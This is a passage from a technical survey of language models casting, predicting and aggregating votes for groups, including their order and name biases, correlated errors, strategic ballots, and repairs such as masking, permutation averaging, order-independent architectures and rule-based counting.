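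Two random ballots of five projects would overlap by about 0.13 on average, so LLaMA-2 without personas did little better than chance. Even at its best, with an overlap of 0.30, GPT-4 picked only a little over two of the five projects chosen by the student it represented.

Reversing the list of projects changed LLaMA-2's overall ranking so much that τ between the two rankings was −0.2. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because moderate changes to the randomness setting left τ above 0.8. GPT-4's ranking was less affected by reversing the list, but reversing only the project numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects up. Neither model simply favoured projects at the top of the list, and each ballot came with a plausible reason, so the effect was visible only in the totals. The students all saw the projects in the same order, so the experiment did not test whether people would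 have been less sensitive to order than the models.

Personas made the models' ballots more like the students', but they also led GPT-4 to follow stated interests too closely. The students gave only about half their votes to projects in their own district and favourite category. GPT-4 gave such projects a larger share, perhaps because a persona leaves out a voter's concern for other people. Asking the models to reflect on their preferences before voting made almost no difference.

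The models' ballots were also too similar to each other. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the average difference between two ballots from 0.44 to 0.67 (where 1 means no projects in common), while τ with the students' ranking barely fell, from 0.39 to 0.37. But the extra variety does not necessarily represent anyone's preferences. For example, 20 random votes scattered across other projects would not represent 20 students who want a skate park.

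Both models are now very old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current ones would vote. However, *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' choices still shift towards the start of a list as the number of options grows, even when the correct answers are spread evenly. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares model agents with people choosing from 48 songs, and its evidence suggests that position bias is larger in people. It also warns that when voters can see earlier choices, a small bias could lead the whole group to favour whatever was at the top early on.

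### Standing in for people who abstain

Models could also vote for people who would otherwise not vote. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; journal version 2026) simulated 363 elections to see whether this would bring the result closer to that of full turnout. Six language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, received descriptions of real voters and cast ballots for them.

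The main measure was the share of a person's pairwise preferences that the model reproduced. The average was 84.5% in US presidential elections with two candidates, 28.0% in a survey about five projects in the Swiss town of Aarau, and 5.7% in Aarau's real vote on 33 projects. The drop exaggerates the difference in skill, since random guessing would score 50% with two candidates and much less with 33 projects. Still, the model clearly predicted voters' preferences poorly in the real Aarau vote.

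The models' winning projects matched the people's much better than the individual ballots did. The match averaged 69.9% under two proportional rules, equal shares and Phragmén's rule. This was 31.6% higher than under the usual greedy method, which funds projects in order of votes as long as they fit the budget.

#### How equal shares works

Equal shares gives each voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they voted for. In outline:

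1. Divide the budget equally among the voters.
2. Take the project with the most votes. If its supporters have enough money between them, fund it and split the cost among them as equally as possible.
3. Go on to the next project, and stop when no remaining project's supporters can afford it.

Suppose ten people have a budget of 100,000. Six vote for both a cycle path and a playground, which cost 42,000 each, and four vote for a garden, which costs 40,000. Ties go to the cycle path.

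The greedy method funds the cycle path and the playground, leaving too little for the garden. Under equal shares, everyone starts with 10,000. The six pay 7,000 each for the cycle path, and the 18,000 they have left between them is too little for the playground. The other four have exactly 40,000 and fund the garden.

Now suppose three of the six do not vote. The garden now leads by four votes to three, so the greedy method funds the garden and the cycle path instead. Under equal shares, each of the seven voters starts with about 14,286. The garden's supporters have about 57,143 and the three remaining supporters of the cycle path have about 42,857, so equal shares funds the same two projects as before.

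#### Why the proportional rules held up better

Majumdar and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results. Under equal shares, cheap and medium-priced projects need little support, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. In the Aarau vote, 84% of the winners still won when 80% of the voters were missing.

This stability is useful, but it makes the match between the models' and the people's winners weaker evidence that the models voted well, because a rule that ignored the ballots would produce a perfect match. Equal shares also funds many more projects than the greedy method, which makes overlap easier. When the researchers counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy method had, the advantage of equal shares fell from 31.6% to 22.8%.

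To study abstention, they used survey answers to pick out voters with low digital skills, little political engagement or little trust in institutions. They removed these people's ballots, replaced some with ballots from models, and measured

recovery = (match with stand-ins − match without them) / (1 − match without them).

For example, if abstention reduces the match with the full-turnout result to 80% and stand-ins raise it to 90%, the stand-ins have recovered half of the loss. They recovered more when the abstainers were people likely to abstain than when they were randomly chosen voters. Recovery was also higher under the proportional rules than under the greedy method, by 7.5% on average, or 6.7% when the methods selected the same number of winners.

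Everyone in this test had voted, so the researchers could check the stand-ins' choices against real votes. People who do not vote may have different preferences. A conventional neural network trained on the same personal information did slightly better than the language models, so the benefit does not depend on using a language model.

Majumdar and colleagues do not recommend replacing people who choose to abstain. Even for someone who would welcome a stand-in, the participation axiom offers little protection, because a stand-in that misjudges their preferences can give them a worse result than not voting.

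### When model voters make the same mistakes

Inaccurate ballots can still produce the correct overall result if their errors cancel out. Suppose 1,000 people prefer a library to a pool by 520 to 480, and language models voting on their behalf get each person's vote wrong 10% of the time, independently. The library then gets 516 votes on average and wins about 95% of the time. But if the models misjudge 10% of the library's supporters and none of the pool's, the library gets only 468 votes and loses, even though fewer ballots are wrong, because all the errors favour the pool.

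Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Across pairs of models, the average correlation between errors was φ = 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two models err on exactly the same questions.

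This figure determines how many independent votes the panel is worth. If k votes each have variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18.

The nine models were therefore equivalent to about two independent voters. With the same correlation, a hundred models would be equivalent to 2.5, and no number of models could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

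The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. A user without an answer key would not know which model was best, so a panel may still be a reasonable choice. But agreement among the models is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it may seem. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, which would have been almost impossible if their errors were independent.

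Using models from different companies helped little, since each of the three most similar pairs had models from two companies. Asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly reduced the panel's worth, to 1.94 votes. Kohli estimates that groups of ten human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people share errors too, though less than these models.

The overlap can be even greater. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models from different companies predicted share prices with an error correlation of 0.96, which makes them together worth only 1.03 independent votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

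These questions all have correct answers, so the formula has to be applied carefully when votes express preferences instead. If 80 of 100 residents want a library, 80 stand-ins should agree, and their agreement isn't an error. The relevant correlation is between the stand-ins' departures from what their own voters want. In the Zurich experiment, for example, GPT-4's preference for cycling projects pushed many ballots in the same direction, and adding more ballots would not have removed this effect.

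### Choosing a rule for a group of agents

Developers also use votes to settle disagreements between AI agents that work on a task together. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 multi-agent systems and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality. They then tested other rules on multiple-choice questions by having ten copies of the same model rank the answers.

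Voting often improved accuracy, but the choice of rule usually mattered little. On one general-knowledge test, a single randomly chosen GPT-4 ballot was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 82.5% for plurality and 81.9% each for Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs. On a harder test, no rule beat the single ballot by more than 0.9 percentage points. Three agents were enough to achieve most of the gains. These results concern accuracy rather than fairness.

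In another condition, an additional copy of the model read all ten ballots and chose the answer. GPT-4 did about as well this way as under plurality (82.1%), but Llama 3 8B scored 36.5%, compared with 45.9% under plurality. This method seldom produced better answers than counting the ballots, and it required an extra run of the model.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten agents with random voters, and the voting rules' accuracy held up until about four had been replaced. This is a mild test because random votes spread across all the answers and largely cancel out, while errors that agents share accumulate on one answer.

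### Strategic ballots

A model might also understand someone's preferences perfectly and still cast a ballot that misstates them. Suppose a plurality vote breaks ties in favor of a. Two people vote for a, two vote for b, and a model votes on behalf of someone who prefers c to b and b to a. If the model votes for c, a wins, which is the worst result for that person. If it votes for b, b wins. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, such opportunities exist under every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner and gives at least three options a chance of winning.

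*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* measures whether models take these opportunities. In each of its 600 elections, the model is given its assigned ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking rule. A program checks every ballot the model could cast, at most 120, to find out whether any would get it a better result than an honest one. In half of the elections, at least one would. Depending on the prompt, the model is asked to vote honestly, asked to get the best result, reminded that honest voting matters, or given the role of an expert in voting theory.

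The study includes the test and some baselines but no results for language models. A voter who picks a valid ballot at random improves the result in 22.0% of the elections where improvement is possible, so a model has to do clearly better than this to show any strategic skill. The test also counts how often a model misstates its preferences when it can gain nothing by doing so. A model that does this often probably misunderstands the voting rule.

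*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) provides the closest evidence on how models behave. In it, agents rank the partners they would like, and a fixed procedure assigns them. The agents mostly reported their true preferences under two procedures where lying cannot help. Under a third, where lying can help, some agents often misreported their preferences and usually got a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by telling the truth. Under a fourth, misreporting often left them worse off. Assigning partners is different from voting, but the results suggest that models sometimes misstate their preferences to get a better result, and that this sometimes fails. Anyone who delegates a vote to a model should therefore tell it whether to state their preferences or seek the best result for them, since both approaches produce valid ballots.

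## Removing the effect of names and order by masking and averaging

When a model combines preferences itself and tests show that names or list order change its choice, a delegator can often fix this without changing the model. The easiest fixes are removing the names from the prompt and shuffling the lists. Averaging over many shuffles takes extra runs. Making a model unable to detect order requires access to its internals and, for good accuracy, usually special training.

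### Replacing names with codes

In masking, a program replaces each name with a code before the model receives the prompt, then changes any codes in the answer back to names. For example, Ana, Ben and Chloe might become Person K, Person R and Person W. If their ballots contain only ratings or rankings, masking completely removes the effect of the names.

The codes themselves can also affect the model's decision. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *AnyJev Technical Report* that models give some answer labels a higher probability whatever the input, and tend to favour earlier letters over later ones. The program should therefore draw new codes for every decision, so that nobody is always Person A.

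A program can mask restaurants too, which stops a model from favouring a restaurant because it is famous. This works well with complete ballots. But if Ana asks for "somewhere with a terrace", the model has to know which restaurants have one, and a description detailed enough to be useful may identify the restaurant.

Free text about people reveals much more about their identity. A message may mention a husband, a school run or a pension, and its spelling, length and formality may suggest the writer's age, education or first language. In the leader elections described earlier, aliases even increased one model's preference for men. Rewriting every message in the same plain style would hide some of these clues, but it could also tone down a serious complaint. The program also has to find every place where one member mentions another, including by nickname.

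Masking can remove information that the group wants the model to use. Suppose a team has agreed that its manager's vote counts twice. The model needs to know which vote to double, but seeing the manager's title may lead it to give the manager more influence than the team intended. The program can replace the title with "Person R, weight 2". If one member uses a wheelchair, the prompt can require a step-free entrance without saying who needs it.

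### Shuffling the lists once

Masked ballots and options still appear in some order, and the order of the options affects even commercial services built for choosing from a list. Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-1*, found that shuffling the options once changed 4.7% of answers from a service called Jev and 7.6% of those from Mercury Decide, compared with 1.3% and 0.7% when they repeated the questions without shuffling.

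Sorting the options alphabetically gives the model the same prompt however the user arranged the list, but it doesn't remove the effect of order. A restaurant whose name starts with A gets the same advantage or disadvantage every time. When Teng and colleagues sorted the options from Z to A instead of A to Z, two open-weight models changed 7.2% and 8.5% of their answers.

A random shuffle gives every ballot and every option the same chance of appearing in each position. If the ballots are masked and contain only preferences, one shuffle and one run are enough to satisfy the probabilistic forms of anonymity and neutrality. But the result may depend on the shuffle, and someone who dislikes it could ask for another, so the group should agree beforehand to accept the first result.

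### Averaging over every order

Averaging removes this dependence on a single shuffle. The procedure is:

1. Put the ballots in one of their possible orders, and the options in one of theirs. The codes belong to the places, so the first ballot is always Person K, whoever wrote it.
2. Run the model and record the probability of each option code.
3. Translate the codes back to the original options.
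4. Repeat this for every combination of orders, and average the probabilities for each option.

The result is a lottery, which gives each option a probability. Suppose Ana prefers x to y, Ben prefers y to x, and a model favours whichever person and option are listed first. It chooses the first option 80% of the time when the first person prefers it and 60% of the time otherwise.

| Order of people | Order of options | Chance of choosing the first option | Chance of choosing x |
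|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben | x, y | 80% | 80% |
| Ben, Ana | x, y | 60% | 60% |
| Ana, Ben | y, x | 60% | 40% |
| Ben, Ana | y, x | 80% | 20% |

The last column averages 50%, so neither bias affects the lottery.

The same holds for any number of people n and options m. Let π be a rearrangement of the ballots and σ a relabelling of the options, which also changes their places in the list. If p is the model's probability for one prompt, the averaged lottery is

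q(x | P) = (1/(n! × m!)) Σ_π Σ_σ p(σ(x) | σ(π(P))).

To show anonymity, suppose the people exchange preferences, which turns P into ρ(P). The prompts now contain the ballots in the orders πρ, meaning ρ followed by π. As π runs through all n! rearrangements, πρ takes each of them exactly once. The sum therefore contains the same terms in a different sequence, so q(x | ρ(P)) = q(x | P).

To show that q is neutral, suppose τ relabels the options, so x becomes τ(x) and P becomes τ(P). Rearranging ballots and relabelling options give the same result in either order, so each term of the average becomes p(στ(x) | στ(π(P))). As σ runs through all m! relabellings, so does στ, so the average is unchanged and q(τ(x) | τ(P)) = q(x | P).

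The proof makes no assumption about how the model behaves, so it holds even for an extremely biased model. It also explains why one random shuffle is enough, since running the model once on a randomly drawn order produces each option x with probability exactly q(x | P).

The drawback is the number of runs. Five people and four options need 5! × 4! = 120 × 24 = 2,880 runs. If the five ballots include two identical pairs, only 30 of the 120 orders of people are different, so 720 runs are enough. With ten people and ten options, there are about 13 trillion combined orders.

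### Using a sample of orders

A random sample of orders gives an estimate of the full average. If V is the variance of an option's probability across all N orders, and the program uses K different orders drawn at random, the expected squared error is

(V/K) × (N − K)/(N − 1).

The second factor is close to 1 unless K is a large share of N, so halving the typical error takes about four times as many runs. The next table gives the standard error in percentage points, assuming five people, four options, and an option whose probability averages 50% across orders with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

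| Orders used | Model reports probabilities | Model gives one answer per order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 11.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| 2,880 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the model gives only answers, each extra run should use a new order, because repeating an old order does not reduce the error that order causes.

Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, tested this on seven open-weight models and multiple-choice questions with six options. According to the formula, averaging over six random orders should leave 16.6% of the squared error of a single order. The measured figures ranged from 16.0% to 16.9%.

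They also found that some sets of orders work much better than others. Many developers use only rotations of the list, which for three options are abc, bca and cab. Across these orders, a comes before b twice, b before c twice, and c before a twice. Rotations therefore can't cancel an effect that favours this circular pattern, but including reversed orders can.

For four options, the orders abdc, bcad, cdba and dacb avoid the problem. Each option appears once in each place, every pair is adjacent equally often, and the set includes the reverse of each order. The program should assign the letters to the restaurants at random. Sets of this kind are called Williams designs. On the six-option questions, they left 5.2% of the squared error for Qwen3.8-27B and 6.6% for Gemma 4 31B, while rotations, which also took six runs, left 13.5% and 11.1%. With an odd number of options, the same balance requires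 at least twice as many orders as options.

Even so, changing the random starting order changed more than 9% of both models' answers with the Williams designs, and about 14% with rotations. Six runs are too few to prevent the starting order from affecting close decisions.

The effect of order is harder to remove from longer lists. Zhang and colleagues tested 11 models on two tasks with 20 options, where reversing the list changed 33% of the answers. Averaging over all 20 rotations of the list reduced this to 14% on one task and 18% on the other, and raised accuracy by 7.2 and 5.9 points respectively. They also tried stopping once one option had a large enough lead. In two of four tests, this roughly halved the number of runs while keeping the estimated rate of changed decisions below 1%.

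Starting the rotations from a fixed order would reduce the number of changed answers to zero, but the choice of starting order could still affect the result, as with alphabetical sorting. Zhang (2026), in *IJev*, reduces this effect by reordering the options after each full set of rotations and averaging over 20 rounds, which takes 400 runs for 20 options. This method made the models' probabilities more reliable than a single set of rotations did, but accuracy was about the same.

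For strong models and short lists, averaging hardly affects accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that averaging over both orders of 1,850 pairs of answers raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 91.6% to 92.2% and three other models' accuracy by 0.03 to 0.76 points. But the main reason to average in a group decision is to treat people and options equally, which these figures don't measure.

#### Averaging rankings

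An early version of this method, called permutation self-consistency, combined rankings instead of probabilities. In *Found in the Middle*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) shuffled a list 20 times, had the model rank it each time, and combined the 20 rankings into one with Kemeny's rule, treating each shuffle as a voter.

In sorting ten arithmetic expressions, the method raised GPT-4's correlation with the correct order from 83.5% to 89.6%, and Mistral 7B's from 34.7% to 52.9%. Five shuffles produced about two thirds of the gain that 20 did. A model trained on shuffled lists gained almost nothing. The method needs only the model's written rankings, so it also works with services that don't report probabilities. To use it for a group, the program would also have to shuffle the order of the people.

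### From a lottery to a choice

The average gives probabilities, but a group usually needs one restaurant. In Ana and Ben's case, x and y both have 50%, so choosing the most probable option requires a tie-break. A fixed tie-break favours a person or an option, so anonymity and neutrality conflict again.

A sample of orders can hide such a tie. With 20 random orders, x might get 53% and look like the winner, but another sample could put y ahead. Choosing the winner this way amounts to a coin toss, which is fair if the program draws new orders each time. If it reuses the same random numbers, the same side may win every week. The program should report a tie when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and let the group toss a coin or use a default it chose in advance.

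Yuan and Yuan give an upper limit of 2E/γ² on the chance that a partial average has a different winner from the full average. Here γ is the gap between the top two options in the full average, and E is the partial average's expected squared error, added up over all options. If E is 0.08 for one random order, it is about 0.004 for the average of 20. The limit is then 0.008/0.09, or about 9%, when the gap is 30 percentage points. When the gap is 10 points, the limit is 80%, which is too high to be reassuring.

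The group could also draw the restaurant from the lottery. This preserves anonymity and neutrality exactly, but an option with a probability of 3% wins 3% of the time, even if everyone prefers another one. Choosing the most probable option avoids most such results, but it can break monotonicity even when the lottery satisfies it. Suppose x has a probability of 40%, y 35% and z 25%. Someone then ranks x higher, and the probabilities become 42%, 58% and 0%. The probability of x has risen, as monotonicity requires, but y now wins.

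### What averaging does not repair

Averaging leaves the model's way of weighing preferences unchanged. In Du's case with two people and five options, C has the highest total rating and D has the highest minimum. If a model chooses C in all 2! × 5! = 240 orders, the average also gives C a probability of 100%, even if the group would rather protect its less satisfied member. If the model chooses C in half of the orders and D in the other half, the average gives each a probability of 50%. That amounts to choosing at random between maximizing the total and maximizing the minimum, rather than compromising between them, and the group still has to say which rule it wants.

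Monotonicity failures can also remain after averaging. Instant runoff treats people and options equally, so a model that applied it perfectly would give the same answer in every order, and averaging would not change that answer. In the 17-voter example, option a would still lose after two voters moved it to first place. If a model satisfies monotonicity in every order, the average does too, because an average can't fall when none of its parts fall. If the model violates monotonicity in some orders, the average may violate it too.

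Bias from the content of messages also remains. The average can still give less influence to people who write briefly, as any anonymous aggregator can. If the prompt uses the restaurants' real names, a famous restaurant can keep its advantage however the list is ordered. Averaging over full relabellings would remove that advantage, but only if the program can also swap everything the ballots say about the restaurants.

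### Models that cannot detect order

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, changed a transformer's position encoding and causal attention, the two parts that carry information about order. In their method, set-based prompting, every option starts at the same position and no option can use information from another, so reordering the options provably cannot change the model's answer. The method takes one run and no training, but it requires access to the model's internals.

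The researchers tested several older models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, on multiple-choice questions. Accuracy mostly stayed within the range produced by reordering the options, although Llama 3 8B Instruct fell below it on one test. Numbering the options improved accuracy but removed the guarantee that order has no effect, because the numbers themselves imply an order. Labeling ballots with codes such as "Person 1" and "Person 2" would create the same problem.

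Accuracy falls partly because models never see such prompts in training. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained Llama 2 7B on these prompts, and its accuracy rose even on questions from datasets it had not trained on. The training had to reward a clear gap between the right answer and the best wrong one, because training that only made the right answer more likely lowered accuracy.

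*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) combined a similar design with training from the start, and let the question's tokens use information from both earlier and later tokens. After ordinary training, Gemma 2B answered 55.2% of a set of science questions correctly on average, but only 23.7% correctly in every order of the options. The Set-LLM version scored 57.8% in every order. Across five models and four collections of questions, one run of Set-LLM beat a majority vote over many or all possible orders in 16 of 20 cases. Keeping the answers identical required 32-bit precision, which is slower, because rounding errors at lower precision depended on the order.

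#### Training for stable answers

Another approach keeps the ordinary design and trains the model to give the same answer when the order changes. A model trained this way can learn to give the same wrong answer every time. To prevent this, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, show the model the same material in eight orders. They reward correct answers and add a further reward when many of the eight answers are correct.

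The next table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B on questions with five documents, only one of them relevant. Stability is the share of the eight orders that produced the most common answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.7% | 81.2% |
| Shuffled copies | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| Order-fairness training | 62.5% | 84.7% |

Across three models and five datasets, order-fairness training raised accuracy in all 15 cases and stability in 14, although many gains were under one percentage point. Training on shuffled copies alone lowered accuracy in 14 cases. Order-fairness training reduces the models' sensitivity to order but does not eliminate it, so it does not guarantee anonymity or neutrality.

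The experiment is still relevant to group decisions because it shuffled documents and examples, which resemble a list of people's messages more than answer options do. But its reward depends on a correct answer, and most group choices don't have one. Rewarding a model only for giving the same answer in every order would not be enough, since a model that always chose the same restaurant, whatever people preferred, would get a perfect score.

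#### Prism-1

Prism-1, which Teng and colleagues released in October 2026, scores each option separately. The model reads the shared context, then reads each option as if it were the only one and judges whether it is the right answer. An option's score is

s(x) = log P(yes) − log P(no),

and its probability is proportional to e^s(x). No option can affect another's score, so neither reordering the list nor adding an option changes the ratio between two options' probabilities. Teng and colleagues also prove the converse. Any method that has both properties and gives every option a positive probability must work with separate scores in this way.

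They compared it with other repairs on five collections of questions with 2 to 20 options. All the methods except set-based prompting used the same 9,100 training questions. In each cell, the first number is for Gemma 4 12B and the second is for Qwen3 8B. The last column shows how often at least one of ten irrelevant additions could change the choice among the original options.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Changed by one shuffle (%) | Changed by an added option (%) |
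|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 80.4 / 77.9 | 7.1 / 7.4 | 11.7 / 11.6 |
| Average over rotations | 81.0 / 77.9 | 2.3 / 3.0 | 4.0 / 4.8 |
| Options sorted A–Z | 81.1 / 78.7 | 0 / 0 | 7.6 / 6.2 |
| Set-based prompting | 48.1 / 50.9 | 0 / 0 | 34.1 / 28.6 |
| Set-LLM | 75.5 / 72.1 | 0 / 0 | 11.2 / 15.7 |
| Prism-1 | 79.5 / 78.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Prism-1 was about as accurate as the ordinary prompt. It was 1.6 and 3.7 points better when a question counted only if the model answered it correctly in two different orders. Prism-1 needs one run, while averaging needs a run for every rotation. It was also slightly faster than the ordinary prompt. Training took less than an hour and a half on one high-end chip. Without training, Prism-1 answered about 30% of questions correctly. It did 3.6 and 4.1 points worse than the ordinary prompt on a collection that none of the methods had trained on. Because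 Prism-1 can't compare options directly, it is a poor fit for questions such as which item is the odd one out.

For group decisions, the more serious limitation is that Prism-1 removes only the order of the answer options. The model still processes the shared context, including the ballots, in order, so the first person's ballot can have more influence than the last person's. A ballot with ratings also lists the restaurants in some order, which can influence the result too. If someone suggests another restaurant and everyone rates it, the ballots change, so the guarantee about added options no longer applies.

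Set-LLM may be easier to extend to people, because Egressy and Stühmer's proof covers prompts that contain several sets. The ballots could form one set and the options another, so the order of the ballots would not affect the model's output. But they tested the method only on answer options. A delegator who uses an ordinary model can already average its answers over different orders of the people. With five people, running all 120 orders may be practical for an important decision, and a random sample of 20 for an everyday one.

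## Letting the model collect preferences and a fixed rule decide

Averaging over names and orders still leaves the model to weigh people's preferences against each other. A delegator can take that job away from the model and give it to a voting rule:

1. The group agrees on the options and the voting rule, and everyone can see both.
2. The model reads each person's message or interviews them, and asks about anything they left open.
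3. It turns the answers into a ballot, such as a ranking or a list of ratings.
4. Each person corrects or confirms their own ballot.
5. Ordinary code applies the rule to the confirmed ballots and reports a winner or a tie.

Anyone who has the ballots can repeat the count and will get the same result.

### What the count guarantees

The result has whatever properties the rule has. If the group uses the Borda count on strict rankings, the result satisfies anonymity, neutrality, Pareto efficiency, monotonicity, consistency and participation, no matter how biased the model is.

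These guarantees apply to the ballots, which may differ from what people want. If r(mᵢ) is the ballot that the model writes from person i's message mᵢ, the whole procedure computes

F(r(m₁), …, r(mₙ)).

If the model reads each message in a separate conversation, with the same instructions and without the writer's name, swapping two people's messages only swaps their ballots, so the whole procedure satisfies anonymity. If the model reads all the messages in one prompt, one person's message can affect another person's ballot, and the order of the messages can matter again.

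The other axioms are easier to violate. If someone adds a sentence praising the winning restaurant and the model reads it as sarcasm, the extra support can make the restaurant lose. When a message leaves out part of a ranking, the model may also fill it in by placing a famous restaurant above an unknown one, which violates neutrality before the votes are counted.

Anonymity also doesn't ensure that the model interprets everyone's preferences equally well. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that a model that misjudges some people's preferences is like a confusing ballot paper. They warn that models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English or another language.

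### How one misread ballot can change the winner

In the seven-voter profile, three people rank a over b over c, two rank b over c over a, and two rank c over b over a. Suppose one of the first three writes, "I'd go for a, though b is closer and nearly as good," and the model records b as that person's first choice. Under plurality, a drops from three votes to two and b rises from two to three, so b wins instead of a, even though the code counts the votes correctly.

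The table shows how this mistake and two others affect different rules.

| Mistake on one ballot | Plurality | Borda scores (a, b, c) | Head-to-head majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | a wins | 6, 9, 6: b wins | b beats both |
| a over b over c becomes b over a over c | b wins | 5, 10, 6: b wins | b beats both |
| c over b over a becomes c over a over b | a wins | 7, 8, 6: b wins | Cycle |
| b over c over a becomes a over c over b | a wins | 8, 7, 6: a wins | a beats both |

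Swapping two neighbouring options on one ballot changes the Borda gap between any two options by at most 2 points. Since b leads by 3, no single swap like this can change the Borda winner, although reading a ballot back to front can. A program can run the same check for any group by trying each plausible misreading and seeing whether the winner changes. It can then ask people to recheck their ballots if misreading them could change the winner.

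The chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of ballots. If a model misreads 5% of ballots independently, a group of seven has a 30% chance of at least one misread ballot. If people catch four out of five mistakes when they check their ballots, the chance falls to 7%.

### Whether people check what a model writes for them

People may not check what a model writes for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview users, write opinions on their behalf and rank possible group statements. Users can edit everything at any time, and they get a weekly email about something their agent did. Of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through one of the platform's own agents, only 8 revised one.

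That could mean the opinions were accurate, but there are signs that they weren't very personal. When agents wrote from stored notes about a user, opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had interviewed the user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who were interviewed may differ from the rest, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

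Habermolt counts an opinion unless the user objects. A safer design shows each person their ballot in plain words, such as "You would rather have Thai than Indian food, and you don't want pizza," and counts it only after they approve it. People may still approve a ballot without reading it. A group can test for this in a rehearsal where the program deliberately swaps two options on some ballots, then count how many people notice.

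Predicting a person's ballot without asking them is riskier. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested how well six models predicted people's choices between pairs of proposals from the programmes of the Brazilian politicians Lula and Bolsonaro. The models beat a rule based only on people's stated political orientation in 21 of 24 cases. When left-wing participants chose proposals from Lula's programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the rule. Even at 80% accuracy, one prediction in five is wrong, which is acceptable in a first draft of a ballot but not in a vote.

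### Turning opinions into ratings

In *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026) studied how models read preferences from restaurant reviews. Five small models and GPT-5.2 each labelled 474 reviews of four London restaurants ten times, using five labels from "very negative" to "very positive". Code then combined the labels, either by averaging them as numbers from 0 to 4 or by a method that rounded intermediate results back to a verbal label.

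Averaging worked better than rounding, leaving about half as much random variation in the review scores. Rounding at every stage left at most two different scores across all the restaurants, which made ties unavoidable. In London, every model's average put all four restaurants in the "positive" category, so only the decimals separated them. Code did the combining in both versions, so the study does not show how a model would do if it weighed the reviews itself.

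The reviewers also gave star ratings, which the models did not see. The models' scores correlated with the stars at 0.75 to 0.82. Depending on the small model, 38% to 66% of the scores rounded to the reviewer's star category. The Ivy ranked first by stars, while J. Sheekey ranked first with four of the five small models. But The Ivy led by only 0.01 points, and it stayed first only 54.5% of the time when the researchers drew new samples of reviewers. A review's text may also differ from its stars, since someone can enjoy an evening and write mostly about the slow service. The different winner is therefore only weak evidence that the models misread the reviews. It more strongly supports telling a group how close the result was.

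Using several models did not help to separate the restaurants. Averaging the models' scores can never give one restaurant a larger lead over another than the largest lead any single model gives it. Averaging does make the result more repeatable.

Some reading errors change the winner under one rule but not another. If a model overestimates all of one person's ratings by the same amount, every option's total rises equally, so the additive rule still picks the same winner, but the least-misery rule may pick a different one. In Du's case with options A to E, D wins under the least-misery rule because both people rate it 4. If the model reads the first person's ratings 4 points too high, C's lowest rating becomes 5 while D's stays at 4, so C wins.

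### When the model also writes the options

A model that writes the list of options can decide the result without changing any ballots, even when the votes are counted correctly. When the seven voters use plurality, a wins if the list contains all three options. If the list leaves out c, b beats a by 4 to 3, and if it leaves out b, c beats a by 4 to 3.

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes options and also predicts votes on them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on small groups in the UK, usually of five people. It works like this:

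1. Everyone privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes 16 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank them, and the Schulze method chooses a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The system repeats this until it has four winners. The people rank those four themselves, and the Schulze method counts their rankings.
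4. Everyone criticises the winning statement. The system uses the criticism to write new statements, and the group votes again.

The Schulze method extends head-to-head majority to profiles with cycles. It compares chains of wins, and a chain's strength is the number of voters behind its narrowest win. In the ten-person cycle from the consistency test, a beats b by 6 to 4, b beats c by 7 to 3, and c beats a by 7 to 3. The chain from b through c to a has a strength of 7, while a's direct win over b has a strength of 6, so b ranks above a. b also ranks above c, because its direct win over c has a strength of 7 and the chain from c through a to b has a strength of 6. The winner is therefore b.

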